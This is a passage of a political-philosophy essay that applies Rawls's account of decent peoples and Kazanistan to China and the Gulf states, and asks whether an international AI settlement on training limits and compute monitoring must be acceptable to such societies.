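3. **Genuine duties.** Its law imposes real moral duties on everyone in its territory. Members see these duties as part of their shared idea of justice, and not merely as orders backed by force.
4. **Sincere officials.** Judges and other officials sincerely, and not unreasonably, believe that a common-good idea of justice guides the law. They are willing to defend its commands in public.
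5. **Consultation.** The society has a "consultation hierarchy", a family of bodies that represent its different groups and that the rulers have to hear.

Under the fourth requirement, officials must sincerely and reasonably believe that the law serves everyone's good. Rawls thinks this belief is unreasonable when the state systematically violates some people's basic rights, so a judge who sincerely approves of persecution fails the test.

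In consultation, people take part as members of groups, such as religious communities or professions, rather than as individual voters. Rawls takes the rationale from Hegel, who feared that individual votes would lead people to think mainly of their private economic interests. At some point in the procedure, members must be able to dissent, and the government must give them a conscientious answer. Officials may not dismiss dissenters as incompetent. Dissenters who are unsatisfied may protest again, and the government then owes them a fuller reply. Dissent must stay within the basic framework of the society's idea of justice, so a decent religious state could presumably refuse to debate abolishing its official religion.

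Rawls says little about why decency requires any of this. Houshmand (2024), in *Gerechtigkeit als Grundlage des Weltfriedens*, offers a plausible reason. People who share a doctrine still disagree about how to apply it. Rulers who never have to explain their decisions cannot show that they are interpreting the doctrine in good faith rather than doing as they please. Their subjects then have no compelling reason to feel bound by those decisions.

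### Kazanistan

Kazanistan, Rawls's imaginary Muslim country, doesn't separate religion from the state. Only Muslims can hold its highest political and judicial offices. Non-Muslims may practise their religions without fear and can rise to senior ranks in the army. Its theologians understand jihad as a spiritual and moral duty. Its rulers have not sought an empire, and they hold that God willed the differences between religions and that only God may punish wrong belief. Rawls says that a similar doctrine existed in Islam some centuries ago and mentions the Ottoman Empire's toleration of Jews and Christians.

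Everyone in Kazanistan belongs to a group that the rulers consult. Each group is represented by a body that includes at least some of its own members. The rulers make the final decision, but they must weigh what these bodies tell them, and officials must justify the decision if asked. Rawls imagines that dissent has already led to important reforms in women's rights. He also requires decent societies to allow emigration and to help those who want to leave, partly because religious freedom in these societies may be unequal.

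Rawls doesn't claim that Kazanistan exists. He points out that, by a very high standard, no reasonably just democracy exists either. He calls something like Kazanistan the best that anyone can realistically hope for. Tasioulas (2002), in *From Utopia to Kazanistan*, rejects that judgement as needlessly despairing.

Rawls observes in a footnote that rulers in the Islamic world have often consulted their subjects to obtain pledges of loyalty or to find out how strong the opposition was. An assembly is therefore weak evidence that a state is decent unless its members can object and get an answer.

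### What well-ordered peoples owe to the rest

In Rawls's account, decent peoples are entitled to more than other non-liberal societies are. They are equal members of the Society of Peoples, his association of liberal and decent peoples, and should not face sanctions meant to make them liberal.

Rawls describes benevolent absolutisms as societies that respect human rights but don't consult their people. He gives them a right to defend themselves, and his account of human rights also protects them from forceful intervention, including economic sanctions. He says almost nothing else about them.

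Well-ordered peoples owe burdened societies help building institutions that work, and this duty doesn't depend on poverty alone. Förster (2012), in *Decent Peace, Stability and Justice*, reports that Chris Brown, a scholar of international relations, suggests that some Middle Eastern oil exporters have the money for a well-ordered government but lack the skills or structures to use it.

Outlaw states have no claim to toleration. Well-ordered peoples may criticise them publicly, deny them economic help and keep them out of cooperative arrangements, and may intervene in grave cases. Rawls says explicitly that even a peaceful state is an outlaw if its policy is to violate the human rights of a minority. He holds the leaders and senior officials responsible, not the population.

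### Förster's search for real examples

Förster asked whether any real state comes close to Kazanistan. Rawls's criteria describe an ideal, so Förster looked for "aspiring" decent regimes, which generally meet the standard but sometimes fall short in minor ways. The evidence covers 2000 to 2009 and comes mainly from the Economist Intelligence Unit, Freedom House and the US State Department.

Förster assessed only two parts of Rawls's definition, participation and basic rights. Förster treated a peaceful foreign policy as a result of decent institutions at home and did not test it. The sincerity of officials proved too hard to measure, since corruption, for example, may indicate low pay or family obligations rather than disbelief in the system. A state could satisfy the participation criterion through elections, political parties, consultative institutions or direct access to the ruler, and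 one of these could be enough. For basic rights, Förster scored the rights to life, liberty, property and formal equality as granted, limited or not granted.

The search first excluded democracies, states that were not autonomous, states that left any of the four rights unprotected, and states without five years of stability. Nine candidates remained, and three qualified.

* **Oman** had an elected council that could question some ministers and comment on economic and social laws, though not on defence or foreign affairs. The sultan also toured the country every year to hear complaints. A royal decree guaranteed basic rights, but the government did not enforce the ban on discrimination effectively, and Förster passed Oman "with deficits".
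* **Qatar** had an elected municipal council with advisory powers, a human rights committee, and radio programmes on which citizens criticised public services. Law and custom still disadvantaged women, for instance in inheritance.
* **Singapore** held elections under universal suffrage, but one party had governed since independence and put obstacles in its opponents' way. Women had equal legal rights, minorities took part in politics, and the courts still imposed caning.

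The United Arab Emirates passed the first round but was not among the three. Bahrain and Kuwait failed earlier, mainly because the authorities rarely punished police abuse and did not effectively protect women from domestic violence. Förster also found it unlikely that any real state respects basic rights while denying its people all participation. If that is right, almost no states may qualify as benevolent absolutisms.

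The case for Qatar was weak even on this evidence. Rawls requires officials to answer people's complaints, and a radio phone-in doesn't oblige a minister to do so. Only about one in eight residents was a citizen. Foreign workers, around three quarters of the workforce, needed their employer's permission to leave the country, and Förster gave the government credit for offering help to workers whose employers abused them. All three states passed only on a weak reading of formal equality. The results show that some states fall between democracy and tyranny, but they cannot show that Qatar is decent today, and they don't cover how the states behave abroad.

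### Conduct abroad

China has not fought a full-scale war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, but in 2016 an international arbitral tribunal found no legal basis for its claim to historic rights to resources across most of the South China Sea. China refused to take part in the case and calls the award null and void. A 2005 Chinese law also provides for "non-peaceful means" against Taiwan's secession. The government regards Taiwan as part of China, so in its view the law threatens no other society. Rawls's theory is little help with this dispute because, as Pogge complained, it never explains what makes a population a separate people.

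Saudi Arabia led a military intervention in Yemen from 2015, with the United Arab Emirates as its main partner. Experts appointed by the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights reported that the coalition's air strikes, and some acts by the other side, may have amounted to war crimes. The coalition disputed the findings and said it had intervened at the request of Yemen's recognised government. Rawls allows wars in defence of allies, so the intervention alone does not prove aggression, but unlawful strikes would breach his limits on how peoples may fight.

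The murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in the Saudi consulate in Istanbul in 2018 is harder to defend. The UN special rapporteur Agnès Callamard concluded in 2019 that the Saudi state was responsible for the premeditated killing. The Saudi government said that agents had exceeded their orders, and a Saudi court convicted eight people. If Callamard is right, the Saudi state killed a critic in Turkey and so failed to respect Turkey's political order.

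The most serious accusation against the Emirates is that it sent weapons to the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group with a record of mass atrocities, during Sudan's civil war. A UN panel of experts called the allegations credible in January 2024, but the Emirates denies them. Sudan sued the Emirates at the International Court of Justice, which dismissed the case in 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on the facts.

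Qatar has the best record of the four. It supported rebels in Libya in 2011 and joined the early stages of the Yemen campaign, but it has mostly sought influence through money, broadcasting and mediation, all of which Rawls permits.

### Xinjiang, religion and migrant labour

The strongest evidence against counting China as decent comes from Xinjiang, the home of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. In August 2022, the UN human rights office found a pattern of large-scale arbitrary detention there, at least from 2017 to 2019, and judged reports of torture and ill-treatment credible. It concluded that the detention of Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim groups may amount to crimes against humanity. The office based its findings on Chinese laws and official documents, satellite images and interviews with 40 people. In August 2024, it said that many of the problematic laws and policies remained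 in place.

In a long reply, China rejected the assessment outright as disinformation from anti-China forces. It said that Xinjiang had suffered years of terrorist attacks, that the camps were lawful training centres that drew people away from extremism, and that all the trainees had graduated by the end of 2019. In October 2022, the Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, not to debate the findings. Qatar and the Emirates voted with China.

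The vote shows how many governments were unwilling to condemn China, but it is not evidence about what happened in the camps. The terrorist attacks were real, and a decent state may prevent terrorism, but not by detaining people on a large scale for praying, wearing a beard or having relatives abroad. If the UN office is right, China fails the second criterion, and Rawls's rule about minorities makes it an outlaw state, however peaceful its foreign policy.

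Saudi Arabia has long banned public worship by non-Muslims and has no churches. That alone is a serious obstacle to counting it as decent, since Rawls requires the conditions for every religion to practise "in peace and without fear". Some readers suspected that Saudi Arabia was the model for his earlier sketch of a non-liberal society, but his later example, Kazanistan, is clearly more tolerant than Saudi Arabia. The Emirates comes closer to Kazanistan, with churches that operate openly and a large Hindu temple that opened in Abu Dhabi in 2024. Qatar allows Christian worship in a designated complex outside central Doha.

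All three Gulf states depend on foreign workers, who make up close to nine tenths of the population in Qatar and the Emirates. These workers have traditionally worked under the *kafala* (sponsorship) system, which ties their legal status to their employer. An employer who can withhold workers' wages, keep their passports and stop them from changing jobs can force them to work, and Rawls's list of human rights includes freedom from forced occupation.

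Qatar has reformed the most. It stopped requiring exit permits for most workers, and in 2020 it let workers change jobs without their employer's permission. It then introduced a minimum wage for workers of all nationalities. The International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, helped with the reforms but reported gaps in enforcement. In 2020, the UN special rapporteur on racism, Tendayi Achiume, described a de facto caste system there based on national origin. Saudi Arabia made it easier for many workers to change jobs in 2021 but left out domestic workers, who are among the most exposed to abuse. In 2022, UN experts asked the Saudi government about allegations that its forces had killed about 430 migrants on the Yemeni border in four months. The government said it had found nothing to confirm the allegations.

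Rawls's wording leaves it unclear whether migrants count as members of a people. A decent society must secure human rights for "all members of the people", while its law imposes duties on everyone in the territory. If migrants are not members, they have legal duties but no right to be consulted. Rawls says elsewhere that human rights bind every society, so he could not allow forced labour on the ground that the victims are foreign. But excluding migrants from the people would still be very lenient towards the Gulf states, because a country where a tenth of residents are citizens could satisfy his consultation rules by hearing only those citizens.

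### Consultation and dissent

China has more consultation than critics usually admit. The Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference brings together more than 2,000 members from over 30 sectors of society, including minor parties, religions and ethnic minorities. This is close to Rawls's picture of representation by groups. Baogang He and Mark Warren describe a wider practice of "authoritarian deliberation", in which officials combine command with public discussion in controlled settings. They think it could lead towards democracy or make authoritarian rule more stable.

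Sinification's *Why Chinese Democracy is Better than Western Democracy* presents a defence of China's political system by Yan Yilong, a professor at Tsinghua University. Yan holds that Western elections provide only procedural democracy, and that China serves the people's "overall, long-term and fundamental interests" because it recognises the people as a whole. An official who believes this may well be sincere, as the fourth criterion requires. Rawls doesn't require Western elections, so much of Yan's criticism of them does not challenge Rawls's criteria. But an appeal to the people as a whole does not show how a minority could object when the state misjudges the minority's interests.

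Ilham Tohti, a Uyghur economist at a university in Beijing, criticised the government's policies in Xinjiang and ran a website meant to promote understanding between Uyghurs and Han Chinese. In 2014, a court sentenced him to life in prison for separatism. On Rawls's account, the state owed him a reasoned answer and then, if he objected again, a fuller one.

In *Decent Democratic Centralism*, Angle (2005) considers whether China could become decent without becoming liberal. Drawing on Chinese political theory as well as Rawls, Angle asks whether a reformed version of democratic centralism, the official principle of the Chinese political system, could be legitimate by the standards of both. The proposal matters because a one-party state looks nothing like Kazanistan, Rawls's imagined decent society, and Rawls deliberately left room for decent societies of other kinds. But the proposal depends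 on reform, so it gives no reason to call the present system decent.

The king appoints all 150 members of Saudi Arabia's Consultative Council. In March 2022, the authorities executed 81 men in one day. According to the UN human rights office, 41 of them were Shia Muslims who had joined protests in 2011 and 2012 calling for greater political participation. The government said the men were terrorists who had received lawyers and fair trials.

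In the Emirates, the Federal National Council has 40 members. The rulers of the seven emirates appoint half of them and decide which citizens may vote for the rest. In 2011, 133 citizens signed a petition for a fully elected council with real powers. The authorities later prosecuted some of the signatories in a mass trial of 94 people, and a UN working group found that 61 of the defendants had been detained arbitrarily. In 2024, a court gave life sentences to 43 people, many of whom had already served their original terms. The government says they belonged to a secret terrorist organisation.

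Förster expected Qatar to move towards an elected Advisory Council. In 2021, citizens elected 30 of its 45 members, although the rules excluded some naturalised families. Three years later, the emir proposed returning to a fully appointed council, arguing that the election had set families and tribes against one another, and about 90 per cent of voters agreed in a referendum. Rawls is ambiguous about whether this prevents Qatar from counting as decent. His guidelines for Kazanistan ask only that each body representing a group include some of that group's members, but he later refers to "elected bodies" when summarising decency. Whichever wording applies, the emir now appoints the people who are supposed to question his decisions on each group's behalf.

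On this evidence, none of the four states is clearly decent. China and Saudi Arabia fail on basic rights and dissent, and both are outlaw states by Rawls's definitions. The Emirates tolerates other religions but imprisons people for political opposition, and it would also be an outlaw state if the reports about Sudan are true. Qatar comes closest to being decent. Whether it qualifies depends on how well it enforces its labour reforms, and on whether an appointed council is enough for consultation and can challenge the emir in practice. These judgements rest partly on findings that the governments reject, and new evidence could change them.

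### Problems with the classification

In Rawls's theory, a society is either well-ordered or not, and how others should treat it depends on which it is. Förster reports the philosopher Simon Caney's objection that this ignores the difference between a society that is almost democratic and one that barely qualifies, and replies that every society above the line deserves toleration. The lack of finer distinctions does more harm below the line, where a state that persecutes one minority at home is in the same category as one that invades its neighbours. The philosopher Henry Shue would separate the two, which seems right because they call for different responses. Rawls writes of "relatively" well-ordered societies, and Förster's scores allow for limited rights, so the theory has some room for a scale. A scale would also suit an AI settlement better, because a government might reliably comply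 with a limit on AI training and still be unfit to oversee rules about surveillance.

Rawls also classifies each country as a whole. Buchanan objects that the populations of states are not "peoples" in Rawls's sense, and that Rawls's principles leave out conflicts between groups inside a state. For example, China's violations of the Uyghurs' rights exclude it from choosing the rules, so the Uyghurs lose any representation they might have had through it. Citing Pogge, Tan (2024) argues in *The Dilemma of Realistic Utopia* that Rawls leaves the members of excluded societies entirely unrepresented.

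Tan, who teaches at a Chinese university, also objects that liberal peoples choose the principles with their own interests in mind, while decent peoples can only accept or reject the result. Tan finds it hard to imagine that decent peoples would accept principles that liberal peoples chose for their own benefit, and thinks this arrangement violates the equality that Rawls promises. This is a fair criticism of the procedure. Rawls even appeals to liberal opinion to support the criteria for decency, conjecturing that most reasonable citizens of a liberal society would accept peoples who meet them.

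The criteria may still be more than liberal preferences, because critics can hold these governments to some of their own commitments. China, Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Qatar have all ratified the UN convention against torture, and China's constitution promises freedom of religious belief. Consultation is harder to defend this way, because the governments say they already practise it and disagree about what counts. *What Self-Governing Peoples Owe to One Another* (Macedo, 2004) sets a demanding standard. A people earns respect when it really governs itself, which means that dissenters, minorities and the most disadvantaged have a voice and that those in power respond to it. Veiled oppression does not qualify. Macedo is a liberal too, but this standard depends on what a society's own members can say to their rulers and does not require a Western constitution.

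Writers on Islam and politics disagree about whether Kazanistan is a good model. Houshmand, writing in an Iranian journal, defends it as a realistic ideal for a Muslim society and rejects the charge that it denies women any meaningful political rights, on the grounds that everyone has some representation. Houshmand also compares such societies with eighteenth-century Britain, which had a constitution and limited representation long before it was a democracy. By contrast, the Sudanese-born legal scholar Abdullahi An-Na'im argues in *Islam and the Secular State* (2008) that Muslims themselves need a secular state, because faith has value only when people hold it freely. If An-Na'im is right, an official religion burdens believers as well as minorities, and liberals who accept Kazanistan out of respect for Islam have taken one side in an argument among Muslims.

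The criteria also apply to liberal states, which is awkward for Rawls. He writes that a society which fights for wealth, resources or empire no longer honours the Law of Peoples and "becomes an outlaw state". A much milder footnote to the same passage concedes that so-called liberal societies sometimes fight such wars, but says this only shows they may act wrongly. Tan complains that Rawls has no answer for a people that turns outlaw.

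In 2003, the United States and Britain invaded Iraq without clear authority from the UN Security Council. They said they were enforcing earlier resolutions and removing a threat from weapons of mass destruction, which turned out not to exist. Kofi Annan, then UN secretary-general, later called the invasion illegal under the UN Charter. Rawls permits war only when a people sincerely and reasonably believes that an expansionist state seriously endangers its security. Even if American and British leaders were sincere, it is doubtful that their belief was reasonable.

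Förster accepts that democracies can become outlaws but thinks a people that commits only minor breaches has dirty hands but remains a member. An invasion that led to many thousands of deaths was not a minor breach. If liberal states can keep their standing after such a war, the Saudi intervention in Yemen cannot by itself disqualify Saudi Arabia. If they cannot, the United States, which would help found both the draft halt and Forethought's project, also lost its standing, at least for a time. Neither answer excuses the detentions in Xinjiang, but a Chinese negotiator could reasonably insist that the same test apply to every party to the negotiations.

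## Whether a settlement must be acceptable to decent societies

Rawls thinks that liberal peoples owe decent ones an international order that both can accept. Perhaps almost no state is now owed this, since China, Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Qatar are not clearly decent. The duty still matters because an AI settlement could last for decades, during which some states will become decent and others will stop being so, and because some reasons for the duty may also apply to societies that are not decent. Kazanistan, Rawls's imaginary society, is a convenient test because he stipulates that it is decent.

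### The argument from toleration

1. Decent peoples are reasonable members of international society.
2. Reasonable members of international society have a claim to common rules that they can accept.
3. An AI settlement would impose common rules on decent peoples.
4. Therefore, an AI settlement that a decent people could reasonably reject is illegitimate.

Not every refusal is reasonable. Suppose Kazanistan's rulers opposed the training limit in clause 1 only because they had invested in a company that wanted to exceed it. Given good evidence that exceeding the limit could kill people everywhere, their refusal would not make the limit illegitimate. They would have a reasonable objection if the limit seriously burdened Kazanistan and a less burdensome rule would prevent the danger, or if the terms gave Kazanistan a lower status than other countries for no good reason.

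The conclusion is slightly too strong. If Kazanistan could reasonably reject the political freedoms in clause 5, other states would have no right to impose them on Kazanistan. But Canada and Japan could still bind themselves to the clause, and the rest of the settlement could still be legitimate for everyone. Clause 1 leaves less room for exemptions, because a training limit that exempts one capable country may protect nobody.

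A settlement clearly binds its parties. A country that stayed outside would face an embargo and perhaps "further measures", and philosophers disagree about whether such pressure needs the same justification as binding the parties does.

### Respect, self-determination and peace

One of Rawls's reasons for including decent peoples is respect. He thinks that to tolerate a society, liberal governments must not only refrain from attacking or penalising it, but also treat it as an equal participant in international affairs and give it reasons for their conduct that it can accept. He expects members of a decent society to take contempt for their society from abroad as a personal injury, and he warns of lasting resentment. He concedes that such societies are unjust by liberal standards, but thinks mutual respect between peoples matters more than pressing them to change. This supports the argument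 directly, because a government can't sincerely treat another as an equal while imposing terms that the other has good reason to refuse.

Self-determination is a separate reason to make a settlement acceptable to decent societies. Shang (2021), in *The Two Faces of Decent Peoples*, draws on the philosopher David Reidy, who argues that a decent society's laws belong to its members because they use their own moral and political judgement in shaping them. Outsiders who override the laws therefore override the members' judgement too. Reidy also points out that at the end of the nineteenth century, neither Britain nor the United States gave women an equal vote. If only liberal democracies had a right to govern themselves, neither country could have objected to foreign coercion to introduce women's suffrage. Anyone who finds that hard to accept about Victorian Britain needs a reason to treat a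 decent society such as Kazanistan differently.

But this argument depends on whether members can make themselves heard. Shang points out that Rawls counts only Articles 3 to 18 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as human rights proper, leaving out Article 19, on freedom of opinion and expression, and Article 20, on peaceful assembly and association. Decent governments must answer dissent, yet a government could apparently honour every right on Rawls's list while breaking up dissenters' meetings and closing their newspapers. Shang would therefore place societies that answer dissenters in a separate category from those that repress them, and would revise the list of rights. This seems right, since a people can hardly claim to have chosen an arrangement if nobody may organise in favour of another.

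Rawls also appeals to peace, starting from the finding that democracies very rarely fight one another. The political scientists Zeev Maoz and Bruce Russett studied pairs of states that shared a border or included a major power, counting each pair once for every year from 1946 to 1986. In more than 29,000 observations they found 32 wars, none of them between two democracies. Rawls expects decent societies to be equally peaceful. His defenders point out that most explanations of the democratic peace don't depend on elections as such. In Kazanistan too, leaders may have to answer to others before they can go to war, people whose needs are met may gain little from conquest, and trade may make fighting expensive.

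This claim is hard to test because Rawls makes peaceful aims part of the definition of decency. As Huseby (2018) notes in *In or Out?*, well-ordered societies that follow the Law of Peoples are non-aggressive by definition. A decent state that invaded its neighbour would no longer count as decent, so no war could disprove the claim. A fair test would identify decent societies by their domestic institutions and then examine their behaviour abroad, but there are very few to examine. Förster, who argues that Rawls shows the way to a "decent peace", found only Oman, Qatar and Singapore. They share no borders and none is a major power, so peace among them is to be expected whatever their institutions.

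There is better evidence that liberal states cause some of the trouble themselves. Doyle's *Kant, Liberal Legacies, and Foreign Affairs, Part 2* argues that liberalism has created a zone of peace among liberal states but has failed strikingly as a guide to policy towards others. Williams (2021), in *Beyond Democracy Promotion*, concludes that Western governments should stop promoting democracy abroad and aim for decency instead, leaving further reform to the societies themselves. Williams expects this to make the world more secure and perhaps, in the long run, more democratic. This is a forecast, but the invasion of Iraq supports at least Williams's warning about force.

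Even so, peace is a poor basis for a moral claim to acceptable terms. If it were the only reason to offer them, the most dangerous states would have the strongest claim, since resentment in a nuclear power might endanger millions and resentment in a small decent country endangers hardly anyone. Decent peoples' claim therefore has to rest on respect and self-determination.

### Whether decent societies are reasonable

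Most critics attack the premise that decent peoples are reasonable, and some of what Rawls says supports them. He calls decency a weaker idea than reasonableness, and he says only that religious doctrines allowing some liberty of conscience, but not full and equal liberty, are "not fully unreasonable". The premise is more plausible if it refers to how a society treats other societies. Kazanistan, Rawls's imagined example of a decent people, offers its neighbours fair terms and keeps to them, so it can be reasonable towards them even if it does not treat its own members reasonably.

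Kok-Chor Tan (not the Tan who wrote *The Dilemma of Realistic Utopia*) thinks liberals cannot set the members aside in this way. In *International Toleration* (2005), he objects that Rawls extends toleration to governments that deny it to their own people. In a democracy, liberals tolerate a church that admits only men to the priesthood, but would not let it write a similar rule into the constitution. Internationally, however, Rawls tolerates a state whose constitution reserves the highest offices for Muslims. Rawls has moved from tolerating non-liberal beliefs to tolerating non-liberal politics, and Kok-Chor Tan sees no good reason why a border should justify the change.

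It is also much easier to leave a church than a country. A woman who leaves her church keeps all her rights as a citizen. If she leaves Kazanistan, she may have to give up her language, friends and way of life, and she needs another country to admit her. Rawls insists on a right to emigrate but lets other peoples limit immigration. She would probably not qualify as a refugee either, because refugee law protects people who fear persecution and a decent society does not persecute its members.

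A dissenter who stays can protest, but perhaps only through representatives chosen by the hierarchy she objects to. Kok-Chor Tan imagines women who can question their subordinate position only through male heads of household or religious leaders. Rawls anticipates part of this problem, suggesting that where a society has oppressed a group, most of the group's representatives could come from among the people whose rights were violated. That would help a woman who wanted better representation for women, but not one who wanted to speak as an individual citizen. Herr (2022), in *Overlapping consensus view of human rights*, thinks Rawls has answered the worry about dissenters by describing Kazanistan as participatory and tolerant. Rawls has answered it for Kazanistan, but other societies could meet his criteria with much narrower channels for dissent.

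Rawls would reply that we cannot know that non-liberal societies deserve sanctions until we have worked out the principles. Kok-Chor Tan answers that we cannot know in advance that they deserve toleration either, which seems fair. His answer leaves open whether Kazanistan deserves toleration.

Kok-Chor Tan does not want liberal states to invade decent ones. He distinguishes judging a government unjust from using force against it. Force requires an urgent wrong, proper authority and a reasonable chance of success, and must be a last resort. Liberal states could instead withhold full membership from decent societies, argue with them in public, and offer trade incentives or, in the right conditions, disincentives. This distinction is less reassuring in an AI settlement. If a few liberal states controlled the supply of advanced chips, they could refuse to sell them to Kazanistan unless it opened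 its highest offices to non-Muslims. They would not be using military force, but Kazanistan's hospitals might depend on the chips, and its agreement would hardly be free.

### Civic respect as a worldwide standard

In an earlier article, *Liberal toleration in Rawls's Law of Peoples*, Kok-Chor Tan (1998) blamed political liberalism itself, Rawls's domestic theory, which looks for principles of justice that citizens with different comprehensive doctrines can share. In Tan's view, Rawls applied this theory correctly to the world, and the result exposed a fault in its idea of toleration.

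Blain Neufeld (2005), in *Civic respect, political liberalism, and non-liberal societies*, thinks Rawls's domestic theory is sound but that Rawls misapplied it. According to Neufeld, the theory's fundamental principle is equal civic respect for citizens, which explains why political power needs a justification that citizens can accept. Most decent hierarchical societies, like democracies, contain people with different religions and moral outlooks, so Neufeld concludes that civic respect should govern relations among their citizens too. On this view, Rawls was wrong to treat these societies as equals when they deny citizens basic democratic rights.

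In a later article, Neufeld (2018) describes civic respect as a form of mutual recognition that should govern how free and equal citizens share political power. Citizens show this respect by deciding fundamental questions with reasons they can share. A Christian in Kazanistan could therefore object that the ban on Christians in high office rests on a doctrine Christians do not hold. The objection would be strong even if the government consulted Christians regularly and treated them kindly.

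If Neufeld's argument is right, the Christian has a complaint against the government of Kazanistan, but it is less clear what follows for Canada. Canadians and Kazanistanis do not share political power as fellow citizens, so civic respect does not directly govern relations between them. A government's injustice at home also does not allow other countries to impose any terms they like on its population. If anything, Neufeld's principle suggests that those who share power under a settlement should justify its terms to the Christian as well as to her rulers. Some philosophers would add that a worldwide liberal standard is itself sectarian.

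The philosopher Pietro Maffettone defends Rawls against a related charge. Rawls says a democracy could keep its citizens united behind one comprehensive doctrine only by using state power oppressively. Kazanistan has an official doctrine and a diverse population, so critics infer that by Rawls's own account it must be oppressive. Maffettone replies that all states use power to limit differences, and that doing so is oppressive only if it violates some standard of justice. If critics use a liberal standard, they have assumed that every society should be liberal, which is what they needed to prove.

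This shows that Rawls does not contradict himself, but not that Kazanistan treats its minorities justly. Kazanistan can also be judged by a standard other than liberalism. Its officials claim to govern for the common good of all its members, and the Christian can ask how excluding her serves that good. Maffettone accepts that liberals' commitment to justice for individuals conflicts here with their commitment to justifying rules to those who reject liberalism. He does not try to settle how much weight each should have.

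Maffettone also responds to Pogge and others, who ask why liberal peoples behind the veil of ignorance would settle for Rawls's short list of human rights when they could demand a liberal one. He replies that their own constitutions already guarantee liberal rights, so repeating these in international law would add little protection and would give outsiders authority over domestic matters. An American delegate, for instance, might support free speech and still not want an international council ruling on what American AI systems may tell Americans. Liberal countries therefore have a reason of their own to keep clause 5 short. This answer is less satisfactory for people in non-liberal countries, whose constitutions do not guarantee those rights. Kok-Chor Tan would therefore have representatives of individuals choose the rules.

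Thomas Porter's *Rawls, reasonableness, and international toleration* (2012) offers a better foundation for the claim to acceptable terms. In Porter's account, the duty to justify comes first and toleration follows from it, whereas many readers assume that Rawls first decided which societies deserve toleration and then included them among those owed a justification. Liberals owe a justification to anyone who complies with liberal principles for institutions that apply to them. Some agents can comply with these principles but cannot accept fully liberal arguments for them, so liberals must look for other arguments that these agents can accept. Decent peoples are such agents because they keep the peace, honour human rights and observe treaties, but do not believe that all persons are free and equal citizens.

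Porter's account avoids the complaint that Rawls assumed from the outset that tolerating decent peoples is valuable. It is also easy to apply. If Kazanistan observed a training limit and admitted inspectors, the other parties would owe it reasons for the limit that did not rely on liberalism. But Porter says more about what liberals owe Kazanistan's government than about what anyone owes the people it governs.

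### Whose acceptance counts

The simplest approach is to count a government's acceptance as its society's, since governments sign treaties and an AI agency could not consult everyone on every inspection rule. The drawback is that rulers can accept terms that benefit them at others' expense.

Another answer is that the people as a whole must accept the terms through its own institutions. This fits the argument from self-determination, since a government that has consulted its members and answered their objections can claim to speak for them. But the groups in Kazanistan's consultation hierarchy might support a measure whose burden falls almost entirely on a small minority. The majority's reasons for accepting a burden it will not bear are weak evidence that the minority has reason to accept it.

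The most demanding answer is that a settlement must be acceptable to each person. This does not require everyone's actual consent, because public reason concerns what people have reason to accept rather than what they say. But it would give individuals too much power if every dissident's rejection of the government counted as a reason to reject the settlement. A dissident may be right that Kazanistan's rulers have no right to sign anything, but a limit on AI training that protects her life does not wrong her merely because those rulers signed it.

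Whose acceptance a settlement needs should depend on who bears the burden. Clause 1 mainly restricts companies and states, so a decent people's acceptance, reached through real consultation, should normally be enough. When a clause gives officials new power over individuals, those individuals must also have sufficient reason to accept that power. Whether they do depends on whether it protects them from something serious and whether a less intrusive measure would work as well. This requirement departs modestly from Rawls, because it applies only to burdens that the settlement itself creates.

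### A monitoring law in Kazanistan

Clause 2 provides an example. Suppose Kazanistan joins the settlement and must show that nobody is secretly training a forbidden system in its territory. Foreign engineers help it install meters in its data centres. Its parliament then requires cloud companies to record every customer's name, how much computation they use, and what they use it for. The interior ministry keeps the records for ten years. The consultative bodies discuss the foreign inspectors at length and approve the law, but pay little attention to the records.

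A group of women lawyers rents a small amount of computing power to run a permitted AI model, which they use to search old court judgments and draft petitions against the rule that reserves high office for Muslims. Under the new law, the ministry can find out who they are, what they are working on and who else is using the same files. The ministry arrests no one, but an official calls some of the lawyers' employers, and half the group leaves.

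The lawyers have good reason to accept inspection, since a dangerous system would threaten them as much as anybody. But they also have good reason to reject a version that keeps the names and projects of small customers for ten years, because concern about dangerous AI does not justify keeping those records. The draft halt sets its threshold for declared facilities at 16 advanced chips, and the group uses a fraction of one. Inspectors could look for large training runs by metering total computation, without knowing who is drafting a petition.

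The interior ministry can reasonably reply that ignoring every small customer might leave a gap, because a company could divide a forbidden training run among hundreds of small accounts. Cloud companies could close much of this gap by recording small accounts under code numbers and watching for groups of accounts that work together. They would disclose a name only if inspectors found such a pattern and an independent judge agreed. If that method failed, the lawyers' objection would be weaker, but they could still object to the ten-year limit and to the ministry's use of the records against them.

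Rawls may not be able to condemn the law, because the government consulted its people and his list of human rights does not include freedom of expression or association. The official's telephone calls may break the duty to answer dissent, but that duty is a general requirement of decency and gives the lawyers no specific protection under the settlement. Other governments could say that respect for Kazanistan requires them not to interfere.

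They would have a point if Kazanistan had devised the monitoring itself, but other states demanded the meters, supplied the engineers and gave the ministry its excuse. Those states are partly responsible for the power the ministry now has over the lawyers, so they cannot treat the result as a purely domestic affair.

Clause 2 should therefore prohibit any use of inspection records except to check compliance, limit what officials may collect and keep, and let individuals complain to a body outside their own government. Kazanistan would struggle to reasonably reject these limits. They only prevent it from using a safety agreement to watch its critics, which a government that really believes in answering dissent has no good reason to want. Kazanistan could still restrict who holds high office and keep the police powers it already had.

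### Societies that are not decent

Huseby finds the position of benevolent absolutisms in Rawls's theory awkward, because liberal and decent peoples may neither admit them as members nor press them to reform. Huseby argues that such a state can still honour the whole Law of Peoples. It can keep treaties, stay out of its neighbours' affairs and respect human rights, even if its rulers do not properly represent its people.

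If a society is owed a justification because it complies with liberal principles, as Porter holds, then a benevolent absolutism that complies with the Law of Peoples should be owed one too, even though it does not consult its subjects. Porter could avoid this by making consultation a separate condition, but would then need a reason for it. It seems better to accept that such regimes are owed a justification. A monarchy that kept every term of an AI settlement would be owed an explanation of why the terms were fair, although its view of them could not substitute for the judgement of its subjects.

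Huseby would instead resolve the awkwardness by making political participation one of the human rights that the Law of Peoples protects. Benevolent absolutisms would then fail to honour the law, and other states could in principle sanction them. That would make Rawls's theory tidier, but an AI settlement would gain little from it, because threatening a peaceful monarchy that obeys the training limit would give it a reason to leave the settlement.

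The case for excluding burdened societies is also weak. Their circumstances keep them from being well-ordered, and many would have no engineers to send to a negotiation on computing limits. The other parties should offer terms that such a society could accept if it had the means to judge them, and should pay for independent advice so that it can judge them.

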